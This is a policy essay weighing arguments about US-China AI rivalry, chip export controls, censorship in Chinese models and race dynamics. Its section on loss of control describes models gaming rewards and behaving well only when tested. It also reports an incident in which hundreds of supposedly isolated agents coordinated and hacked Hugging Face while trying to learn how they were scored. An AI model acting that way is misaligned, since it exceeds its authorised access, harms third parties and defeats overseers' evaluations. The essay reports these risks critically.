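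*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* makes a related objection to Amodei, who accepts that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression in China. Repression at home doesn't by itself make a government dangerous to Americans, but it does show what the government is willing to do when nobody can stop it. That matters if AI also makes it harder for other countries to stop it.

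### Political censorship in Chinese models

Tests of Chinese models support the claim that the party's political priorities influence AI. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for help with political activities, varying only the location of the activity. The table shows the share of English-language requests that the models refused.

| Models from | Set in China | Set in a foreign country | Set in a fictional place |
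|---|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| United States | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Moonshot's Kimi gave a detailed plan for organising a lawful petition in a Canadian city. When asked the same question about Chinese cities, it recommended official channels instead.

The Chinese models refused 60 percent of requests for help with collective action, compared with 33 percent of requests that only expressed an opinion. They even refused 54 percent of requests to mobilise people in support of the government. A chatbot that refuses such requests is much less useful to protesters than to the officials monitoring them. Earlier research on Chinese internet censorship similarly found that officials tolerated some criticism but suppressed posts that could bring people together.

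In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers, but the gap was smaller on less sensitive questions. The US government's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published by NIST, found that the model agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English.

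None of this proves that Chinese regulation caused the difference, because the models also differ in their training data and their makers' choices. American models avoid some subjects too. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent of requests based on Wikipedia articles, while DeepSeek refused about 2.5 percent. But DeepSeek's refusals were concentrated on topics such as free speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals, a pattern that commercial caution alone is unlikely to explain.

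The censorship in Chinese AI models seems to spread abroad less readily than the models themselves. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that the American company CTGT trained a new model on the answers of a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps. The new model said the evidence showed that China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested only one pair of models, and most people will use a model without modifying it. Still, a company abroad that dislikes the censorship can probably remove much of it, while people in China who depend on approved services cannot.

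### Surveillance for sale

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, examines China's use of AI in policing, courts and prisons. *Chinese Surveillance and AI* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a summary that calls China the world's largest exporter of AI-powered surveillance technology. The trade is older than modern AI. According to Radio Free Asia's *China's homegrown tech boosts global surveillance, social controls* (2025), China had reportedly sold Zimbabwe radio jammers by the mid-2000s, and it later exported facial recognition cameras and equipment that blocks chosen keywords online.

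Many governments have ordinary reasons for buying surveillance systems. Perth USAsia Centre's *Surveillance for sale* describes how Chinese companies sell ready-to-use "safe city" systems at competitive prices to governments struggling with crime or political instability. Police can use the same cameras to catch car thieves and to identify demonstrators, so the number of systems sold is a poor measure of how much repression they cause.

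Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, says China's exports have helped foreign autocrats stifle dissent, and warns that a Chinese lead in AI could strengthen repression around the world. Jeffrey Ding rejects this reasoning in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He compares it to the old American belief that the internet would spread democracy, and quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who doubt that Chinese infrastructure makes governments repressive if they weren't already.

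Ding is probably right that a mayor in a stable democracy won't become a tyrant by buying cameras. The danger is greater in countries whose rulers want to repress people but can't afford enough police or can't trust them. Cheap automated surveillance could help those rulers significantly. But face recognition doesn't need the world's best model, and China became a major exporter of it while its AI was behind, so lengthening the American lead from five months to eight would barely reduce these exports.

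### If one person held the power

If AI obeys its makers and gives whoever controls it overwhelming power, that person might no longer need voters, soldiers or a party. The ruler's character could then matter more than the country's constitution, and very different people could come to power in either country. A completely secure ruler would also have less reason to crush dissent, and could make everyone rich while giving up little. On this view, keeping cruel people from controlling AI is more important than making sure it is controlled from America.

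The assumption that secure rulers are mild is weak. Deng Xiaoping allowed far more economic freedom than Mao, but he also approved the 1989 crackdown. Much of the freedom he granted served the party, which needed economic growth to recover its legitimacy. If rulers grant freedom because they need people to work and cooperate, they lose that reason once AI does the work.

AI could weaken democracies too. According to one theory, Western elites extended the vote partly because they feared strikes and revolutions. AI systems are unlikely to strike, and automated weapons are unlikely to join a rebellion. An American government that no longer depended on its citizens' labour might gradually stop listening to them.

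American institutions could still affect who gets the power and whom those people try to help. The United States naturalises at least several hundred thousand immigrants a year, while China grants citizenship to almost none. An AI built to serve the American nation might therefore serve a broader group of people, though this would do little for the billions who belong to neither country.

The case for preferring an American lead is clearest if AI leaves both political systems much as they are, with elections and courts in America and one-party rule in China. But that is also when leading in AI would give a government the least additional power. The more AI transforms politics, the less anyone can predict how the two governments will behave from how they behave today.

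### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government and Anthropic have already fought publicly over who sets limits on the military's use of AI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk and blacklisted it.

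The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). In September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, finding "ample support" for the label (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s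 Case Next?*, 2026).

Both sides of the wider argument can cite this case. An American company publicly refused the military's terms, sued, and won in one court. It is hard to imagine Moonshot doing the same to the People's Liberation Army. But the American government punished the company for asking it not to do two of the things people fear China will do, and so far the government has faced few consequences.

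The government also had a reasonable concern. The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. If a private company can decide which military operations its software will support, its unelected chief executive has a kind of veto over them. The public has good reason to distrust unlimited control by either the Pentagon or Anthropic.

### A government and the people who run it

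A person can prefer the American constitution to one-party rule without trusting whoever would control American AI. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 should ask what the Trump administration and three or four companies would do with it, because the next president doesn't take office until January 2029. If they expect it in 2035, they can't know who will be in charge. American government is preferable in large part because its leaders can be replaced, but that helps only if they are replaced before they have used AI to make themselves impossible to remove.

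Amodei takes this danger seriously, ranking democracies with advanced AI second among the threats, after the Chinese Communist Party. He ranks AI companies fourth, which he admits is awkward to say as the head of one. He opposes using AI for domestic mass surveillance or propaganda. For example, a government might record conversations in public places, which he thinks may be constitutional. Until recently nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but a government could use AI to estimate each citizen's loyalty from them.

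Automation also removes people who might object. Fisher's *Liberty by Design* points out that employees refuse illegal orders or report them, and that most soldiers would not fire on civilians. A commander with a fully automated army would not need their cooperation. Amodei expects AI to remove these human limits in China, but they matter in a democracy too, so supplying AI to a democratic government can weaken the checks that justified helping it. The Decoder notes that Anthropic reaches classified networks through partners including Palantir, whose software immigration officers also use to track down migrants.

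A rough calculation helps to compare the two dangers. Let L be the chance that the United States leads, and c the chance that whoever controls its AI then escapes democratic checks. If a Chinese lead is never accountable, the chance that an accountable government leads is

L × (1 − c)

With L at 85 percent and c at 50 percent, this is 42.5 percent. Raising L by five percentage points, perhaps through tighter chip controls, adds 2.5 points, while lowering c by five points, perhaps through better laws on surveillance and military AI, adds 4.25. At this value of L, lowering c by a point helps more than raising L by a point whenever c is above 15 percent. The inputs are guesses, and the formula treats an unaccountable American government as no better than the Chinese one, which is probably too harsh. But because the United States is already ahead, protecting its democracy from its own AI could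 easily do more good than making its lead more secure.

### The choice from abroad

People in other countries can't vote in American elections, so they benefit less from American democracy than Americans do. For example, an elected Congress gives an Iranian little reason to feel safer if American aircraft have bombed their city. In a Gallup poll, both the United States and China had negative net approval worldwide.

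How much a country cares which government leads in AI depends heavily on its location. Taiwan, Japan and the Philippines face Chinese territorial claims and depend on American protection, so they have strong reasons to want the United States ahead. A government in Africa or Latin America may care more about whether AI software is cheap and works in local languages than about which country leads.

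The leading models belong to American companies, although Anthropic writes of keeping "democracies" ahead and companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply essential parts of the chip industry. Washington's June order barring foreign nationals from Mythos applied equally to Chinese and German citizens. Allies could reasonably want a firm promise of access before they make sacrifices for an American lead.

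Most countries don't have to choose one side's technology, either. Ding points out that even Perplexity, an American AI company, has offered its customers Moonshot's Kimi and an uncensored version of a DeepSeek model. A government that combines Chinese models with American chips might prefer an American lead to a Chinese one. But it might still hope for a short lead, rather than the 12 to 24 months Anthropic wants, because two competing suppliers would give it lower prices and more freedom than one.

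## How racing changes the risk of accident and war

If both countries believe that winning the AI race matters, each has a reason to take risks to win it. Critics argue that this makes everyone less safe, whoever is ahead, and they are probably right about accidents. But chip controls could raise or lower the risk, because they make the rivalry more hostile and also give the leader more time to be careful. American companies have used only a little of that time so far, and China's government doesn't seem to be racing to superintelligence. China has answered American controls with export bans of its own, but it has kept talking to the United States about AI safety.

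### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

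| Outcome | Value to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and its AI works | 1 |
| Another team wins and its AI works | 1 − e |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

Here e is enmity, or how much a team minds another team winning. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is small, the teams have similar capabilities, so cutting corners can easily decide the race.

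Take n teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, and that all choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's victory is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

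s = µ / (en)

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race to build the first powerful AI, in which teams can move faster by taking fewer safety precautions. If no team knows how capable it or its rivals are, each chooses a safety level of µ/(ne), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Here n is the number of teams, µ is how much capability matters relative to skimping on safety in deciding who wins, and e is enmity, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind a rival winning and 1 if it considers that as bad as a disaster. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so there is a 50 percent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety and the risk in the model disappears.

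Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when every team knows every other team's capability. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | What they know about capabilities | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nothing | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | Everything | 67% | 42% |
| 5 | Nothing | 80% | 60% |
| 5 | Everything | 83% | 67% |

Enmity and extra competitors make a race more dangerous. Better knowledge of each other's progress can also add to the danger, because a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

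These percentages aren't forecasts. The model has a single finish line, nobody can correct a mistake after crossing it, and every precaution slows development. Abiri disputes that last assumption and argues that well-designed rules often help companies innovate, though much of the research supporting this concerns environmental regulation. Many politicians, however, believe that safety slows development. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which didn't become law. Its supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China.

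### Which rival the leader has to beat

The same model contains an argument *for* chip controls. Suppose everyone knows that the leader's capability is ahead of the second team's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can still win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to it. Overtaking therefore isn't worth the risk as long as

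s ≤ Δ / e

The leader can choose more safety when its lead is longer or when losing matters less to its rival. If a five-month lead corresponds to Δ = 0.25 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses s = 0.5. If chip controls lengthen the lead to eight months, Δ rises to 0.4 and the leader can raise its safety to 0.8. But if the controls also raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, its safety falls back to 0.5 despite the longer lead.

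This sums up the disagreement between supporters and critics of the controls well, but it leaves out the competition among American companies. Δ is the gap between the first team and the second, and both are American. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are much closer to each other than Moonshot is to any of them. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, the Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026) similarly observes that American companies cite China as the reason they can't stop, yet the fiercest pressure seems to come from one another.

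Withholding chips from China does not change the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. It gives American companies more time only if they slow down together, either by agreement or because the government makes them. Their behaviour towards each other gives little sign that they mind losing to each other less than losing to China. If they do, their own race would be less intense than the model suggests.

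### Being overtaken, going to war and losing control

Rendall and colleagues think an all-out race would expose the United States to three dangers. The first is losing the race. America is ahead now, but its lead could shrink considerably if the race frightened Beijing into concentrating China's chips in one laboratory.

The second danger is war, which could happen even if no one builds superintelligence. A country that fears falling behind may hand more military decisions to AI to act faster. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand", a system for launching nuclear missiles largely automatically if an attack killed the leadership. Governments are also likely to misjudge each other's strength, because AI is harder to count than missiles or planes, so two countries could each expect to win the same war. A government that wrongly believes its rival can destroy its nuclear weapons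 may fire them early in a crisis.

It is hard to say how much of this risk comes from the race to superintelligence. Armed forces would adopt AI for targeting and cyberattacks even if nobody had heard of AGI. Rendall and colleagues also concede that politicians who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war to prevent it. So convincing governments that the race is decisive could make the world more dangerous, even if the claim is true. It would also give them more reason to sabotage each other's projects.

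The third danger is loss of control, in which neither country wins. Developers train AI partly by rewarding behaviour that looks right to them, and a capable system may find an unintended way to get the reward. During training, they can see what a system does but not why. A model whose goal is to help people may look identical to one that behaves well in order to pass tests, and the leading models can frequently detect when they are being tested. If a system became much more capable than people while pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend, they might be unable to correct it or shut it down. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 percent gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

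In a minor example this July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The evaluator METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on a message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring them. This was far less serious than an AI takeover, but theorists had predicted this kind of behaviour, and it happened at one of the best-funded developers.

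Racing makes loss of control more likely if it leaves less time to notice and fix problems in AI systems. It can also change how much risk officials accept. In the model, a government that thinks a Chinese victory would be 30 percent as bad as human extinction will accept up to a 30 percent risk of extinction to prevent one, even if China's AI would be perfectly safe. Each government will accept more risk if it thinks the other is careless. Suppose the first government also expects China's AI to have a 30 percent chance of causing extinction. If a safe win of its own is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, letting China win is worth 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the government will accept a risk of up to 51 percent.

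### What American companies have done with their lead

Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion from the danger of losing control. He argued in a 2024 essay that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it, for instance by spending some months on safety research just as AI began to improve itself rapidly. A developer eight months ahead can stop for six and still be first. On this view, anyone worried about accidents should want to keep chips from China.

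The record of 2025 and 2026 gives this argument some support. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public while its partners patched their software. OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says it did so because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. OpenAI had also paused training for two weeks in the summer as a precaution.

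These decisions set the companies back somewhat but reduced the lead only slightly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about a month after it had planned to release the earlier model. Postponing a release also doesn't slow research, because the company can use its chips for other models. Delaying a release is the right precaution against misuse by customers, but it is less useful against loss of control, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI and no customer was involved.

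Both companies have also weakened their promises to stop. OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This policy follows the logic of the race model, although OpenAI said it would first check that adjusting the requirements didn't meaningfully increase the risk. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Critics cited that decision in the open letter described in The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

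In September, Amodei proposed that developers "pace the frontier", and in a rare show of agreement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk concurred. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column, calls the phrase "incredibly hollow". The agreement at least suggests that the companies would rather slow down together than alone, as one would expect if their main rivals are each other. The government would probably have to organise a joint slowdown, because competitors who agree among themselves to delay their products risk breaking antitrust law. President Trump, who has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", has shown little interest in doing so.

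Supporters of the controls can reply that it is too early to judge. Aschenbrenner wanted to save the lead for the most dangerous period, and a company that used it all up in 2026 would have none left. That is reasonable, but it relies on someone choosing to use up the lead later, when the model is more valuable and being first is more tempting. Rendall and colleagues also doubt the next step in Aschenbrenner's plan, in which Washington uses its strength to make Beijing accept a safety regime, because China might refuse or attack first.

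A lead in AI gives developers the option to slow down, which is valuable even if they rarely use it. If American and Chinese models were equally good, Amodei and Altman would find it much harder to argue for any delay.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

As Chan told Congress, Chinese policymakers care more about using AI than about reaching AGI. Their "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets no date for AGI. Rendall and colleagues don't see the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and they see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

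Some Chinese companies are racing to build AGI in the same sense as OpenAI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that superintelligence was the ultimate goal, and DeepSeek's founder has talked about AGI for years. In April 2023 the Politburo, which leads the Communist Party, called for attention to the development of AGI, but there is no evidence that the government has joined the race.

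The Chinese government's actions are better evidence than its statements. It has held back purchases of Nvidia's chips, whereas a government that expected the race to end in two years would surely buy every chip it could. Beijing seems to be planning for a contest that lasts decades. As far as anyone can tell, it also hasn't forced its developers to pool their compute. A secret state project is possible, but it would need a large share of China's chips and several very visible power connections.

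Chinese officials take some of the dangers seriously. The second version of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a standards committee published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that worry Anthropic's researchers. But Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart.

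According to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), Chinese officials have nevertheless dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and regard calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks Americans were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up. A country that is behind has an obvious reason to think this way. China may not stay cautious if it catches up.

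If American companies paused for six months, Chinese developers would keep going, but they would have fewer new American models and methods to copy, so the United States would probably lose less than six months of its lead. It would lose more if the pause convinced Beijing that China could take the lead.

The United States isn't consistently racing either. Selling H200s to China would be strange for a government that expected superintelligence soon and thought the winner would rule the world.

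### China's answer to the controls

In the clearest case of retaliation, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States on 3 December 2024, the day after the Biden administration tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment and memory chips. Manufacturers use these metals in products such as semiconductors, infrared sensors and ammunition, and China produces most of the world's gallium.

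China's restrictions on rare earths, a group of metals needed for powerful magnets, have more than one cause. China introduced them in April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs. It greatly expanded them in October, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) recounts. That was ten days after the Commerce Department extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. The expansion looks like a response to export controls, though tariffs and port fees were also in dispute.

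The two governments made a truce a few weeks later. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its controls on rare earths and other critical minerals and stop retaliating against American chip companies. China suspended many of the measures rather than eliminating them. The first suspensions lasted a year, and this November China extended them by about two months. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) gives 27 January 2027 as the new end date for the suspension on gallium, germanium and antimony. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that the truce never covered the ban on supplying American military users.

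The short extension gives Beijing a convenient way to respond to the new rule on remote access, since the metals suspension ends three weeks before the deadline for data centres to get their licences. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures against the rule, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that Beijing is waiting to see how Washington enforces the rule, and that Xi wants stable relations before a party congress in 2027.

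So far, this conflict is economic and has probably not changed the risk of war much. Its main effect has been on the export controls themselves. Washington has already softened its stance on the H20 and the Entity List, partly to protect relations with Beijing. The case for tighter controls therefore depends partly on whether the United States would keep them if China cut off a metal that American factories can't replace.

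### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and China claims the island as its own. Before Trump's May visit, the party newspaper People's Daily called Taiwan "the biggest point of risk" between China and the United States, according to Fortune (2026). Rendall and colleagues think a race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

Export controls could add to the risk of war by changing what each country would lose in one. If China could buy Nvidia's chips freely, it would depend on Taiwan's factories and would suffer if a war destroyed them, whereas under export controls the loss would fall mostly on America. The Institute for Progress estimates American production in 2026 at 43 to 111 times Huawei's, including chips made in Taiwan. If a war stopped Taiwanese production and factories elsewhere could replace only a tenth of the American total, the ratio would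 fall to between 4 and 11. A Chinese leader who believed that AI would determine which country dominated the century might be tempted to attack Taiwan to narrow America's lead.

There are good reasons to doubt that the AI race would decide whether China attacks Taiwan. If a war cut off Taiwan's chip supply, American companies would still have the millions of chips they already own. China buys many other kinds of chips from Taiwan, and the harm it would suffer from a war would far outweigh its gain in relative computing power, even before counting the risk of fighting the United States. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is also much older than the AI boom. In August 2022, two months before the first broad chip controls, China held what were then its largest exercises around the island in response to a visit by the American politician Nancy Pelosi.

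Selling chips to China would also do little to restore its dependence on Taiwan, because Beijing is deliberately reducing that dependence. The controls probably have a small effect on the chance of war over Taiwan, though nobody has measured it. That effect would grow if China's leaders came to share the belief that the first to superintelligence wins everything. Hearing American officials say so repeatedly would be one of the things most likely to persuade them.

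### Talking while tightening the controls

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the official safety talks then stopped for two years. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new intergovernmental dialogue (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026), but they signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026).

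The September summit in Washington went slightly further. The two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, due to meet next in November, and agreed on a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has explained which incidents would count or what either side would have to tell the other. The two governments may not even agree on what to call the technology. The White House said both countries would call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI" throughout.

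Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the remote-access rule took effect. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). China's account said that AI should always stay under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government put that promise in a written statement. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi reached a similar understanding that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Biden administration tightened its chip controls two weeks later.

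Chip controls haven't stopped the two governments from talking, which they did within days of new restrictions in 2024 and again this year. But the controls may limit what the talks can achieve. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. If Chinese officials believe this, they will be reluctant to discuss what their models can do. A dispute over one issue can also stop talks on another, as when China suspended nuclear arms control talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

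At Shenzhen, however, the United States was the more obvious obstacle. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi gives up little by taking this position, because rules that slow the most advanced models would mainly slow American companies. No one can know whether he would accept the same rules if China were ahead.

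Some cooperation doesn't require trust or a slowdown. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) argues that the United States has an interest in Chinese developers keeping control of their AI whether or not it trusts their government. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised people from firing nuclear weapons. American laboratories could similarly publish methods for detecting deceptive models, and chip export controls wouldn't stop them. They would have to choose what to share, since some safety methods also make models more useful. Under the race model, explaining how to control an AI is also safer than revealing exactly how close one is to the next breakthrough.

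Agreeing to slow down would be much harder. China would have to accept a pause while it was months behind the United States, whose government has said it wants the largest possible lead. A shortage of chips might make China more willing to sign, because it would lose less by stopping. But the shortage would also give Beijing reason to suspect that the United States wanted the pause to last only until its next model was ready.

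## What each view implies for selling or withholding chips

People can agree about how much the AI race matters and disagree about selling China chips, or the reverse. The choice also depends on whether withholding chips lengthens the American lead for good or only for a few years, how much the lost sales cost, and whether controls make the race more dangerous. The United States also has many options between selling freely and banning all sales. It could rent out chips, sell chips but withhold the machines that make them, or offer chips in return for an agreement to limit AI.

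### Four combinations of belief and policy

Feith thinks the outcome of the race matters enormously and wants to withhold nearly everything that could help China. In June he asked senators to pass six bills covering chip sales, chipmaking equipment, remote access, smuggling, distillation and the use of Chinese machines in subsidised American chip factories. He called the bills interlocking, since a ban on sales achieves little if Chinese companies can rent the same chips in Malaysia.

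Amodei agrees. According to Patel, he compared selling China chips to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and boasting that Boeing had made the casings. In a 2024 essay that The Cairo Review quotes, he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage, perhaps only a temporary one, partly by keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would then use that advantage to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until even its worst adversaries were better off giving up the competition.

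Huang also says that America must win, but he thinks it should do so by selling chips. When Patel argued that the next few years were critical, Huang replied that this made it even more important for the world's models to run on American technology in those years. Patel also noticed a tension between Huang's claims that Nvidia's chips are good enough to beat Huawei's in an open market and that China will do about as well without them. Huang answered that buyers who can't get the better product take the only one available. That is true, but the better Nvidia's chips are, the more it must hurt Chinese developers to go without them.

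In The Cairo Review, the technology analyst Paul Triolo calls for easing the controls because he thinks nobody can win the race. He thinks the controls have cost companies hundreds of billions of dollars, blocked cooperation on safety and made war over Taiwan more likely. He also worries that AGI may be close and that racing towards it is dangerous. He wants the two governments to start talks about AGI, and suggests relaxing controls on inference chips to build confidence. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, also opposes the controls, but because it thinks AI progress is gradual and there is no superintelligence to race towards. It also doubts that a lead of six or nine months in chips would decide a war.

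Finally, someone can think the race matters less and still want to restrict chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren comes close to this view. According to Hendrix, who published a transcript of the December hearing, she wants to rein in AI development at home. But she also said that no Americans she had met, whatever their views on regulation, wanted to "let the Chinese military use America's own AI technology against us". This is a reason to withhold chips even if being first doesn't matter, though Warren didn't say the race was unimportant. Someone could also refuse to supply China's police on human rights grounds, or withhold chips now to trade them later for an agreement to slow AI down.

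These reasons support different rules. A ban on sales to the military and police would address the first two if it worked, but the Chinese government can give them chips that civilian companies bought. Someone who wants leverage has to restrict sales to civilian companies as well, and be willing to lift the restrictions if China agrees to the deal.

### A break-even test

A simple calculation shows where these people disagree. It needs five quantities:

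- *a*, the months that controls add to the American lead over the next few years
- *b*, the months they take off the lead later, by speeding up Chinese chipmaking
- *v*, the value to the United States of one month of lead
- *s*, the cost of lost sales and influence
- *r*, the cost of any added risk, such as accidents, retaliation or war

Restricting chips pays if

v(a − b) > s + r

The illustrative cases below assume s = 30 and r = 10, so the controls cost 40. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

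| Case | a | b | v | v(a − b) | s + r | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long gain, valuable lead | 6 | 2 | 20 | 80 | 40 | Restrict |
| Long gain, less valuable lead | 6 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 40 | Sell |
| Net loss of lead, less valuable lead | 2 | 3 | 5 | −5 | 40 | Sell |
| Net loss of lead, valuable lead | 2 | 3 | 20 | −20 | 40 | Sell |

In the first two cases the controls add a net four months, so they are worthwhile if a month is worth more than $10 billion. Two people who agree about everything except v could therefore want opposite policies.

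In the last two cases, the controls shorten the lead overall. Restricting sales then loses $45 billion if a month of lead is worth $5 billion and $60 billion if it is worth $20 billion, so higher stakes strengthen the case for selling. Feith is arguing for something like the first case, while Huang's argument resembles the last. Even if they agreed on the value of winning, they could still disagree about chips because they differ on whether a is larger than b.

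The figure for s is also open to dispute. The Internet Governance Project cites an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that export controls since 2010 reduced the market value of affected American companies by $158 billion, or about $1 billion per company, while the Chinese targets lost $18 billion. The American loss is far more than 30, but it covers many products besides AI chips, and a fall in share prices reflects what investors feared rather than the sales companies later lost. For AI chips, s may now be close to zero, because Nvidia can find buyers outside China for nearly everything it makes. With s = 0 and r = 10, the controls would break even in the first two cases if a month of lead were worth only $2.5 billion.

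### What the sum leaves out

The test treats a month of lead today as worth the same as a month in 2035. Suppose that in the last case a month is worth $40 billion now, because AI is about to reach a decisive stage, and only $10 billion later. The controls then gain two months worth $80 billion and lose three months worth $30 billion. The net gain of $50 billion exceeds the $40 billion cost, so restricting is the better choice even though it shortens the lead in the long run. Someone who expects the contest to be decided late would value the later months more.

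The added risk r could also be negative if American developers used a longer lead to make their models safer. In the second case, restricting exports would be the better policy if this safety benefit exceeded the added risk of conflict by more than $10 billion.

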